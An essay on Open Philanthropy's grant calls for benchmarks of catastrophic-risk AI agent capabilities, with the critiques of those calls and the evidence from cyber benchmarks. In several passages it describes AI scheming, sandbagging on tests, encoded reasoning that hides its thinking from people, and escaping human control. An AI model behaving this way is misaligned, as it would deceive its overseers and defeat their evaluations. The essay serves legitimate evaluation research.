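# Benchmarks for AI agent capabilities relevant to global catastrophic risk

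## What Open Philanthropy asked for and why

Benchmarks for AI agent capabilities relevant to global catastrophic risk are standard sets of tasks that test whether AI systems can do things that might contribute to a disaster, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or doing the work of a leading AI researcher. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of enormous harm, such as one that threatens billions of lives. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a complex goal over many steps with limited supervision, usually through tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Most agents today pair a large language model (LLM) with a program that carries out the actions the model picks and returns the results to it.

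Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has twice offered to pay researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents, in November 2023 and in early 2025. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to the copy of its home page at Longterm Wiki, and has supported work on AI safety since 2015, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

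Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, the text of the 2025 call, defines four terms. A task is a single problem or scenario for a model to solve. A benchmark is a standardized set of tasks meant for repeated use, and it need not be public. A test is the act of measuring a model on one or more tasks. An evaluation is the whole process, including the choice of tasks, the conditions, the grading and the reporting. In Cybench, a benchmark of security exercises, each exercise is a task, and running the exercises on a new model shortly before its release is a test. The evaluation also includes how many attempts the model got, which tools it had and how the testers reported the results. A good benchmark can be used in a bad evaluation, so the 2025 call also offered money for the science of evaluation and for outside testers' access to models.

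### From the first call to the second

In 2023 Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks from which people could extrapolate whether and when LLM agents would replace humans in large professions, hugely speed up research and development, or be able to steal billions of dollars or kill thousands of people. Almost no benchmarks available then made this possible. Most put self-contained questions to a chatbot. Of the few that tested agents, some used text adventures or video games, whose link to real-world ability is debatable, and most of the rest set simple tasks such as looking up a fact on the web. A perfect score on those tasks would not show how close an agent was to doing something consequential.

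The funder summarized its criteria as "three Cs". The first was construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In practice this favored tasks from real professions. The second was consequential tasks. The hardest ones should take a typical expert in the field a few hours or more, and success on them should plainly matter. (The webinar slides for the call, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, mention the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's idea of telling an AI system to make a million dollars.) The third was a continuous scale. Scores on several older benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, which gives poor warning, so the funder preferred partial credit and tasks ranging from easy to very hard. To get these properties, it would accept benchmarks that were expensive, needed human graders,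 or had only ten or twenty tasks. Grants were to run from $300,000 to $3 million. The call closed in July 2024 after paying out $25 million.

The 2025 call offered more, from $200,000 to $5 million per grant, according to Open Philanthropy's launch post, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. It closed in April 2025. Its part on benchmarks dropped effects on the labor market and covered only capabilities relevant to catastrophe. It asked for tasks that would take a world-class expert days, where the 2023 call had asked for tasks that would take a typical expert a few hours. A continuous scale, one of the three top priorities in 2023, became optional.

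### The argument

Open Philanthropy's case starts from disagreement among experts about LLM agents. Some expect these agents to outperform human professionals at almost every task before long, while others expect a modest effect in a few areas. To illustrate the disagreement, Open Philanthropy cited a 2023 survey of machine-learning experts, whose median date was 2048 for the automation of all tasks and 2120 for the automation of all occupations. This is slightly odd evidence, because the 72-year gap is between the answers to two questions rather than between two groups of experts, and it probably better shows how much such forecasts depend on wording. However, the argument depends only on experts disagreeing, which they do.

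People who disagree this much can still agree on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a set action, such as pausing training or tightening security, if a model reaches a stated capability. Someone who thinks the capability is fifty years off loses little by accepting the promise, and someone who expects it next year gets some protection. Open Philanthropy cited the safety commitments that sixteen AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul as an example of the growing interest in this approach.

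A promise to pause once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack is only as good as the test for that ability. If the test misses the ability, the developer won't pause, and if it raises a false alarm, the developer halts a harmless model and will be slower to halt the next one. In the launch post, Open Philanthropy gave another reason to want good measurements, which is that they might reduce disagreement about the risk. Doubts about losing control of AI often come down to doubts that AI systems could become effective agents with long-term plans, which can be tested.

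Open Philanthropy considered the tests of early 2025 inadequate. Some were close to saturation, the point at which models score so near the maximum that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. Its example was LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark on which the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model had matched or beaten humans in two of five categories, though that is still some way short of saturation. The tests also omitted important abilities. LAB-Bench tests skills such as designing protocols and reading tables and figures, but not whether a model can help with a piece of biology research from beginning to end. Cybench tests a precursor of dangerous hacking ability, but not the discovery of elite zero-day vulnerabilities, which are valuable software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A high score on such tests could not show that a model was able to cause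 serious harm, although a low score could help rule that out.

Both examples came out of the 2023 call, and government testers in Britain and the United States had already used them on new models. Open Philanthropy was therefore criticizing benchmarks that it had funded and that had succeeded by the usual standard of being used.

### Four capabilities and the threats behind them

Open Philanthropy named four capabilities it especially wanted the new benchmarks to measure, drawing on a list of possible "tripwires" by Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders.

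The first capability on the list is AI research and development, meaning the automation of many or all of the tasks that top AI researchers and engineers now do. AI systems that improve AI could advance capabilities faster than society can adapt. Open Philanthropy also wanted this capability measured as an early indicator for other fields. Machine learning gives quick feedback, needs little physical work and has plenty of training data, and AI companies have a strong commercial reason to automate it. If agents become good at research, they will probably do so in machine learning before biology, chemistry or weapons development.

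Open Philanthropy also asked for benchmarks of rapid adaptation to, and mastery of, novel adversarial environments, which means working out and executing a winning strategy in a complex contest the agent has not met before. This ability matters in scenarios where an AI system escapes human control and has to withstand people's attempts to stop it. The funder wanted to see the ability carry over, without special tuning, from unfamiliar games to cyber conflict to acquiring resources in the real world, so skill at one game would count for little.

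A related worry is that AI systems could undermine human oversight through capabilities such as scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative), situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) and persuasion. A system strong in these could mislead the people who check it and make its test results unreliable.

For cyberoffense, the last of the four, Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in benchmarks that cover the "entire kill chain", security jargon for the full sequence of an attack, from scouting a target to doing the damage. It also wanted scores tied to the operational capacity of specific attackers, so that a result would show roughly what kind of group the agent could match, rather than just a percentage such as 61%.

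Biology, the subject of LAB-Bench, is not on the list. Open Philanthropy would still consider it, or any other unlisted capability, if the applicants had a specific threat model (an account of how the harm would come about) showing that a catastrophe of that kind requires the capability.

Open Philanthropy required every task in every benchmark to test autonomous operation, whatever the capability being measured, because it traced most of the catastrophic risks it cared about to systems that act by themselves. The tasks had to make the AI system break a complex problem into parts, pursue the objective over multiple steps and cope with surprises without human guidance. This requirement excluded studies of what a person can do with an AI system's help, even those directly relevant to catastrophic risk, such as studies of how much a chatbot helps a novice in a biology lab. Open Philanthropy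 noted this limitation in one such study that it otherwise recommended.

### What a proposal had to show

Open Philanthropy's five required criteria included relevance and agency. For relevance, it preferred tests of a specific dangerous capability to tests of a general precursor, so it favored a hacking benchmark over a coding benchmark, and one aimed at the main bottlenecks in an attack over both.

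Open Philanthropy again asked for construct validity, as it had in 2023, but described it in more detail. Scores should correspond to real-world performance at both the high and low ends. Tasks should be bottlenecks or necessary difficult steps in a route to catastrophe, and should resemble what human professionals do, ideally with the same tools. Open Philanthropy welcomed small subtasks for distinguishing between weak models, but to score highly, an agent had to identify the subtasks itself and chain them together. The benchmark also had to include the hardest tasks that the threat involves.

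Open Philanthropy wrote that tasks would probably need to challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Recent results on hard benchmarks supported this high bar. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the best models scored under 2% when it was released, but by the time of the call OpenAI had reported 25% for its model o3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o3 had reached 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for human experts.

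The fifth criterion was good scientific practice. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to keep a representative set of tasks private and compare scores on the private and public tasks, since a model may have seen the public ones in training. It also asked them to document the exact model, the prompts and the scaffolding, which is the software that turns the model into an agent.

Open Philanthropy also welcomed, but did not require, several other features. A benchmark could be compatible with common software such as Inspect, the British government's open-source testing framework. It could also give fine-grained scores instead of pass or fail, let the agent get feedback and try again, and include scores from human professionals and novices for comparison.

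To illustrate the criteria, suppose a university group had applied to build a benchmark of 150 capture-the-flag tasks from old student competitions. In each task, the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. The agent works alone with a terminal and the usual tools, and it scores nothing unless it finds the string. The hardest task takes a strong student an afternoon. The group will publish the whole set.

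This benchmark passes on agency. It is borderline on relevance because its tasks are on the right subject but test only a precursor to dangerous hacking. It fails on difficulty because the tasks take an afternoon, not the required several days. It also fails on construct validity, since each exercise is designed to have a flaw within reach and leaves out most of what would surround that flaw in a real attack. Publishing everything breaks the rule about a private set, and solutions to old competitions are often online anyway. The all-or-nothing grading would have lost the group only a bonus.

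In a revised proposal, the group starts the agent outside a simulated company network, knowing only the company's name. The agent has to scout the network, find an undocumented flaw, break in, move from machine to machine and copy a guarded file, without being told these steps. A team of top professionals needs a week to do this. Shorter tasks cover the separate stages so that weaker models can score above zero, and several of the networks stay private. The group pays professionals and novices to attempt the same tasks, records every detail of the setup, and uses the results to determine what class of attacker a given score corresponds to. This proposal would appear to meet Open Philanthropy's criteria, but a reviewer might still ask whether anyone is defending the network, since real companies monitor theirs.

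### What the money bought

The description of one large gift closely matches that second proposal. Good Ventures' page *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records a June 2025 award of $3,390,000 over three years to the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures is the partner foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Professor Dawn Song leads the project, which is to evaluate LLMs "across the full cyber-attack kill chain". According to the page, the gift came from a call for improving capability evaluations, which is the 2025 call.

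The grant page lists no results, so it is harder to say what the grant has produced so far. The most likely candidate is *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published a year after the award, with Song as the last-named author. It contains 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The agent works in the project's actual build environment, with a median of about 613,000 lines of code to search. It has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and then write a patch, which the graders check against the developers' own tests to make sure nothing else broke. Agents did well at patching but much less well at finding and triggering the flaws.

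This is a serious piece of work by the standard of realism, but "end-to-end" here means the life of a bug, from discovery to repair, not the course of an attack. Patching is a defender's job, and Shi and colleagues present the benchmark largely as a contribution to defense. It doesn't test scouting a target, breaking into its network, moving around inside or stealing data. Its predecessor, *CyberGym* (2025), has 1,507 instances from 188 projects and mainly tests whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. *CyberGym* appeared in the same month as the award, so the award is very unlikely to have funded it.

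Another benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), covers a later step of an attack, but still only one stage. In each of its 898 instances, the agent gets a demonstrated vulnerability and must produce a working exploit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) reviewed the field and found that benchmarks did not yet cover the full cycle of attack and defense. It proposed filling this gap with simulated systems modeled on real attacks. Judging by the published work, the funder has so far received a large and careful test of the early part of an attack. The Berkeley grant runs until about mid-2028, so the full-attack benchmark may still arrive.

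No grants for the other three capabilities are on record under the 2025 call. More grants are on record under the 2023 call, mainly for hacking benchmarks. The largest of these went to a team under Percy Liang in July 2024 (Good Ventures, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). The latest dates from April 2025 and counts as part of the 2023 call, though that call had closed months earlier (Good Ventures, *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*).

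| Recipient (2023 call) | What the benchmark tests | Sum | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Cyberoffense | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Maryland | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli | Cyberoffense | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | Hacking | $265,000 | Good Ventures |
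| Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton University | AI research | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University | Academic machine-learning research | $756,396 | Good Ventures |
| Matthew Kenney | Speeding up AI research | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and conducting science | $1,700,000 | Open Philanthropy |

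Hacking accounts for $7.4 million of the $12.2 million in the table, and AI research for $3.1 million. The table includes nothing on mastery of novel adversarial environments or the undermining of oversight. The closest work to the undermining of oversight is two studies of encoded reasoning (roughly, reasoning that a model puts into a form people cannot read), funded at $244,614 and $218,000. Both appear in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, a list of ten awards from June 2025. The Berkeley gift is the only one of the ten with "benchmark" in its title.

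Several other grants might belong to the 2025 call, though they aren't labeled as part of it. An early-2025 list from Open Philanthropy includes $680,000 to Daniel Kang for research on AI benchmarks, $70,000 to the research group Epoch AI for improvements to FrontierMath and $37,000 to the biosecurity group SecureBio for benchmark improvements. The largest grant went to the research institute RAND in September 2025: $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to develop evaluation methods and test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. That is twice the call's ceiling, which suggests that the grant was made outside the call.

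A week before the deadline, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that many strong proposals for GCR-relevant benchmarks had already come in, and urged people to apply in the other two areas instead. A shortage of applicants therefore does not explain the thin record. Either few of those proposals passed the later rounds, or Open Philanthropy funded more of them than its public pages list under the call.

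## Objections to funding the benchmarks, and the replies

Most of the critics quoted here share Open Philanthropy's fear of an AI catastrophe. They doubt that better benchmarks make one less likely, and some think benchmarks could hasten one.

### Speeding up AI

People who want to make AI more capable also need good benchmarks. Researchers use scores to see which changes to a model work, and high scores on commercially useful tasks attract investment. If the world isn't ready for very powerful AI, then bringing it sooner does harm, and a foundation that funded benchmarks to reduce the risk of catastrophe would be adding to that risk.

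Ajeya Cotra, who ran the 2023 call, accepted much of this. She wrote before the launch that she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. But she thought it would do more good than harm by convincing people that such AI was close, if it was, and by making it possible to tie precautions to capabilities. The call excluded projects to build more capable agents. The launch slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, add that grantees could reduce some risks by not releasing their benchmarks.

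Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argued for openness in more detail. Christiano had helped start ARC Evals, now METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times the harm from accelerating AI development. He argued that the people advancing AI fastest already know what their models can do, so sharing the information mostly informs outsiders such as policymakers.

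Christiano also thought that early progress uses up easy improvements, which slows later progress. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later. A day later might be worth two days now, because researchers would have powerful systems to study. On these figures, the half day regained is worth as much as the day lost. But the figures are rough. He was sympathetic to estimates of the time regained from 0 to 0.9 days, and at 0, nothing makes up for the lost day.

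He also argued that agents built from language models are fairly safe because they work through steps that people can read. Oliver Habryka, a critic in the comments, expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks instead, which would make them hard to audit. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, so the case for openness doesn't depend on who was right about agents.

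### Cotra's survey

In September 2023 Cotra asked 47 people whether her plan would do more harm than good. She chose relatively senior people who had worked full time on existential risk from AI for several years, and tried to include academics, AI company staff, policy specialists and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism. She was worried about the "unilateralist's curse". If ten funders could each launch a risky project and only one thinks it wise, the project still goes ahead, and that funder has probably misjudged it.

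Each person received a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the likely grants. The main question asked for an overall view of the plan, ignoring whatever else Cotra could have done with the time and money. Thirty people replied:

| Overall view | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

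They were less comfortable with the idea at first. Only 16 liked it immediately, and 11 felt torn. Twenty-five rated the independence of their views on the subject four or five out of five.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, 25 of the 47 would still be in favor. The choice of the 47 is a bigger problem. As one commenter complained, Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, picked the sample herself, and opened her request by saying that she wanted to launch the project. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and people who may one day want a grant have some reason to be encouraging. One of the 30 who replied was Christiano, who is married to Cotra. She disclosed the marriage and barred ARC Evals from applying.

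I doubt a neutral pollster would have found a majority against the plan in this community, but the survey is weak evidence of how large the majority in favor was.

The survey was also about a draft of the 2023 calls, which covered real-world capabilities in general, so it provides little direct evidence about the 2025 call.

Jonathan Uesato, one of the respondents, was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, because they are more focused on safety, have less ambiguous results and do less to advance AI in general. By this reasoning, the 2025 call was safer than the plan he had approved. That seems right for cyberoffense but less convincing for AI research and development, since those benchmarks measure an ability that AI companies badly want to improve.

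### Grants to people who build agents

In 2024 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that at least two grants under the 2023 call had gone to professors who develop agents. On this view, a foundation that thinks faster progress is dangerous was supporting the people who produce it. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a benchmark of software engineering, separate from its grant for a benchmark of AI research. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the software engineering project, stated on LinkedIn that his goal was to build intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Graham Neubig, who led that project, had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software.

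Open Philanthropy had anticipated this problem. At the launch webinar, Max Nadeau, a staff member, said grantees would often have to build a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

The commenter who gave the fullest answer on the forum said that someone can do both helpful and harmful work, and a funder can reasonably pay for the helpful part. A grant might free up money for the harmful work, but it might also draw the person's attention away from it. Benchmarks are also unusually easy to check, so the funder can tell whether it got what it paid for. In reply to the objection that benchmarks give developers a target, he thought a new one would mostly replace others that were about as good for that purpose. He was still mildly skeptical of the grants because he suspected that most such projects turn out to be underwhelming.

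Another reply was that the grants should be judged by whether they would attract academics to AI safety. On this view, spending $1.5 million would probably not be worth it if it led to one extra researcher a year later, but almost certainly would be if it led to ten. The two replies show that the recipients' other work is poor evidence of harm on its own, since the people best able to build a hard test for agents will often be people who build agents. They do not show that the money did no harm.

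### False security, and no plan for bad news

Nate Soares of MIRI, who answered "no idea" in Cotra's survey, thought there was a good chance that tests would "provide a false sense of security" and miss the real problems. He saw no workable plan for responding to the results even if the tests succeeded. He predicted that once dangerous capabilities arrived, developers would either train their models in ways that defeated the tests, or realize they were in deep trouble and have to slow down and find another approach. He preferred to start immediately on hard limits to what AI systems may do. Tests could help enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

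Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give the first half of this worry a mathematical form. They place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. At each level $u$ the tests have a detection rate $r(u)$. If a model's true danger $y_t$ has passed a threshold $y^*$, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

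$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the model has reached 10. With a steady detection rate of 0.5, the chance of a miss is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. If nobody funds good tests above level 6 and the detection rate above that level drops to 0.1, the chance rises to $e^{-0.9}$, or about 41%.

Competition can produce this drop. In the simulations, developers spend less and less on new tests as they race to be the first to release their models. The early tests keep the estimate accurate until the models become too capable for them to measure. The danger is greatest at that point, because everyone has come to trust the tests based on their good record. This supports Soares, but also the funder, since a foundation has no product to release and can pay for the tests that developers neglect.

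The second half of the worry gets less attention. Bova and colleagues note that even a good estimate may not be acted on. A developer facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then put its effort into justifying the dismissal. But their equations cover only detection and assume no false alarms. Their numbers are illustrative, and they acknowledge that detection rates are hard to infer from real tests. The paper explains how competition could undermine testing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

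*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer whose model fails a set of tests should pause certain work, and that other developers, once notified, should pause related work too. They would resume only after analyzing the dangerous capability and putting adequate precautions in place. This addresses Soares's objection about procedure, but not his deeper doubt about whether anyone would know what precautions were adequate.

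A commenter in the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) argued that testers create false security if they don't get the full ability out of a model, and contribute to acceleration if they do, because they are publicly working out how to make models more capable. One reply was that the second danger is small, since METR worked hard to improve agents' scores on its own tasks and gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to train better models. That result is reassuring about coding, on which developers spend heavily, but other participants thought that testers could still be missing a lot of ability in areas where developers have made less effort.

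### The charge of "safety-washing"

When Open Philanthropy announced the 2025 call, a commenter objected to its purpose. The commenter wrote that tests feed into AI companies' safety frameworks, which are "safety-washing" and better understood as roadmaps to a future nobody survives. The commenter also wrote that the disagreements about AI risk that better measurements are supposed to help settle are "performative", and that no decision can be based on tests such as Cybench or RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks.

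The announcement's author replied that companies were not the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks should not determine in the long run which models are released or what safeguards they need. Many skeptics of catastrophic risk sincerely hold their views. Open Philanthropy considers Cybench and RE-Bench useful but imperfect proxies for abilities relevant to the threats, and says they will have to become harder and more robust before anyone can rely on them.

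The last point amounts to saying that part of the objection is correct and is a reason for the call. The first point, however, weakens Open Philanthropy's earlier argument for benchmarks, which partly cited promises that companies made in Seoul. If the benchmarks are not supposed to reduce risk through company promises, the case for them depends much more on governments.

### Acceleration since the calls

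There is no clear public evidence that a developer has trained its models on a benchmark funded through either call, but some of the benchmarks have become prominent. Cotra said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that many standard evaluations now use Cybench. When companies release models, they publish hacking scores in their reports on whether the models are dangerous, which is roughly what the funder wanted.

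Software engineering is a more worrying case. Companies advertise their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, when they release new models, as a participant in the *AI overhang* discussion observed. Narasimhan's group at Princeton released SWE-bench in October 2023, before the call opened, so the grant can't have funded it. But the advertising does show that a benchmark by one of the disputed grantees could become the kind of target the critics feared.

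The best-documented complaint concerns METR's time-horizon chart, which neither call funded. The chart tracks how long a task models can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, argues that the chart has probably increased existential risk. Its main evidence is a January 2026 article by two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who cited METR's data and called the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that the industry adopted as a schedule. The chart can have this effect even if no one trains on the tasks.

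Training toward the tasks would also be easy. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that the best models of 2025 fell in the range from one to four hours, which contained only 14 tasks, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer that trained its model on cybersecurity contests could improve its result, perhaps without meaning to.

None of this establishes how much faster AI has advanced as a result. Investors who cite a chart might have invested anyway, and a commenter on *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* replied that the chart came out in March 2025, too late to affect the earlier models on it. That limits how much of the trend the chart can have caused, but not how much it has affected investment since then. The essay also doesn't object to tests that favor a safer direction for AI, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. A benchmark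 of hacking ability falls somewhere between those tests and the ones the essay criticizes.

Cotra, who has since joined METR, said in the interview that she was "pretty happy" with the $25 million of benchmark grants. She acknowledged that a skeptic could say she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas with less effort. But she no longer expected benchmarks alone to make anyone sound the alarm. They saturate and harder ones replace them, and even a perfect score on all the current ones would not convince her that a model could take over the world. She would rather watch whether AI companies are making discoveries faster than before, which she called "a very late but also very clear signal". In 2023 she had accepted some acceleration in exchange for an early signal.

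## Whether the scores show how dangerous an agent is

A benchmark score might rule out a dangerous ability or confirm one. Luca Righetti argued in 2024, on a blog that Cotra edited, that a model that failed the tests of the time was probably safe, but that it was unclear whether a model that passed them was dangerous.

Righetti used biology as an example. Suppose a model answers difficult questions about viruses as well as PhD students who can look things up online. This tests only knowledge, so the testers next check whether the model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. Even if it can, a novice might not know what to ask or might lack the manual skill to follow the advice, so the next test has to take place in a laboratory. At each stage, a skeptic can reasonably object that making a weapon is harder than passing the test. Righetti feared that models would soon pass every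 existing test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify a pause.

He wanted testers to work backward from a test convincing enough to justify costly action. For biology, he suggested giving non-experts $50,000, a basic laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. A commenter asked what would follow if both groups mostly succeeded. That result would be alarming, but safeguards on AI models would do little about it. Open Philanthropy's rule that agents must work alone avoids this complication, since there is no novice to help, but the test still differs from the real thing.

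### Failure is weak evidence too

Barnett and Thiergart, of MIRI, doubt even the reassuring half of Righetti's argument. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they accept that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much, but they think failing one shows very little about what the model can't do.

Part of the difficulty is chance. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate still compatible with those failures, at 95% confidence, is

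$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 30 attempts without a success, this bound is 9.5%, so the model might still succeed almost one time in ten. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 attempts without a success. Even 1% may be too high if attempts are easy to repeat, since an attacker who tries a hundred times at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied tests of this kind to published evaluations. Several widely cited findings that a model lacked a capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. Stopping as soon as the results are clear enough can reduce the number of trials by up to 40% on average, but checking several capabilities at once increases it. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests, ruling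 out a success rate of 1% or more on each of ten capabilities takes 528 straight failures per capability.

All these scores depend on how the testers ran the model. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, can change them greatly. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With better scaffolding from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts, according to Barnett and Thiergart. Thousands more failures under the original setup would have made the testers more confident in an underestimate of the model's ability.

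A model might also recognize the test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators could not then judge its ability from its failures. Fine-tuning may bring out the hidden ability if there are examples to train on, such as known software flaws, but there are no examples of attacks that no human has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about testing for misuse by people, because testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. Testers can also have advantages, such as a version without safety training. To assess a system acting on its own, testers would have to find every ability it might use.

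A large enough margin can make up for some of this. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could argue that their systems are safe, rates arguments from inability as potentially strong. We can conclude without 299 trials that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, won't cause a catastrophe. But the margin shrinks as models improve, and according to *Safety Cases*, a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably already have some of the dangerous capabilities.

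### Cyberoffense

Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest. The outlet AI World reports that the hardest tasks took nearly 25 hours and that early scores were about 17%. The best agents of 2024 solved only tasks that the first team had solved in 11 minutes or less.

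Models saturated Cybench about a year and a half after its release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report released with the model), Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 93% of the tasks on a single attempt, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved each of them within 30 attempts. A later model, Mythos Preview, solved all 35 tasks in a smaller set on each of ten attempts.

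Opus 4.6 still failed many of the hardest hacking tasks that Anthropic's staff tried, but it solved all of the company's own network challenges. Anthropic treats these challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk because they cover an attack from scouting the network to removing data. But it rated none of them above medium difficulty, or about four hours of one person's time, while Open Philanthropy had asked for tasks that take days. The objection Righetti described could therefore still apply to Opus 4.6's perfect score.

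CyberGym uses real software, which removes one reason for doubt. To reproduce a known vulnerability, the agent has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. Mythos Preview scored 83%, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the benchmark as essentially saturated. About 5% of the vulnerability descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't make clear that crashing the program through a different flaw counts as a failure. If any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. An attacker would not care which flaw the agent found, so the official score probably understates the relevant ability.

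ExploitGym has a similar hidden ceiling. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the kind of exploit it requires, so the highest possible score may be about 65%.

Epoch AI also compared scores with what models had done outside the tests. It made a single index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some observers had thought the two models were about equal, partly because both scored near the maximum on the benchmarks they were looking at and partly because some tests had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

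Anthropic's own trials on real software supported the index. Mythos Preview often produced exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models rarely did. The evidence on finding new flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026, when selected companies got access to the model, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for that search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

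Curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, offers some evidence for this. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw.

Epoch AI concluded that there was a clear gain in building exploits but not in finding flaws. No unsaturated benchmark at the time tested the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code alone. CyberGym-E2E may help measure this skill, since agents still struggle to find flaws on it.

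So the scores do track a real skill, at least for exploits and when someone combines enough unsaturated tests. The evidence for this is good, but it comes from software that its owners had opened for inspection, while an attacker has to get past people trying to stop the attack.

Reassuring results in this field can quickly become outdated. In one study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND gave people eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025 to solve a set of capture-the-flag tasks. The chatbots gave no statistically significant help, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), the team gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no knowledge of hacking. Both the models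 and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

Sperisen and colleagues used target systems that did not respond to attacks, so they don't conclude that any novice can now break into a company. They want tests with active defenders who can notice and respond to an attack, and they think simulated networks without defenders, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, may soon be saturated too. Tests with active defenders would cost much more, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were. Testing offense alone also leaves out the help AI gives defenders.

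### AI research and autonomous operation

METR released RE-Bench in late 2024 to compare agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents made quick progress and then stalled, which was a good reason at the time to doubt that they could replace researchers.

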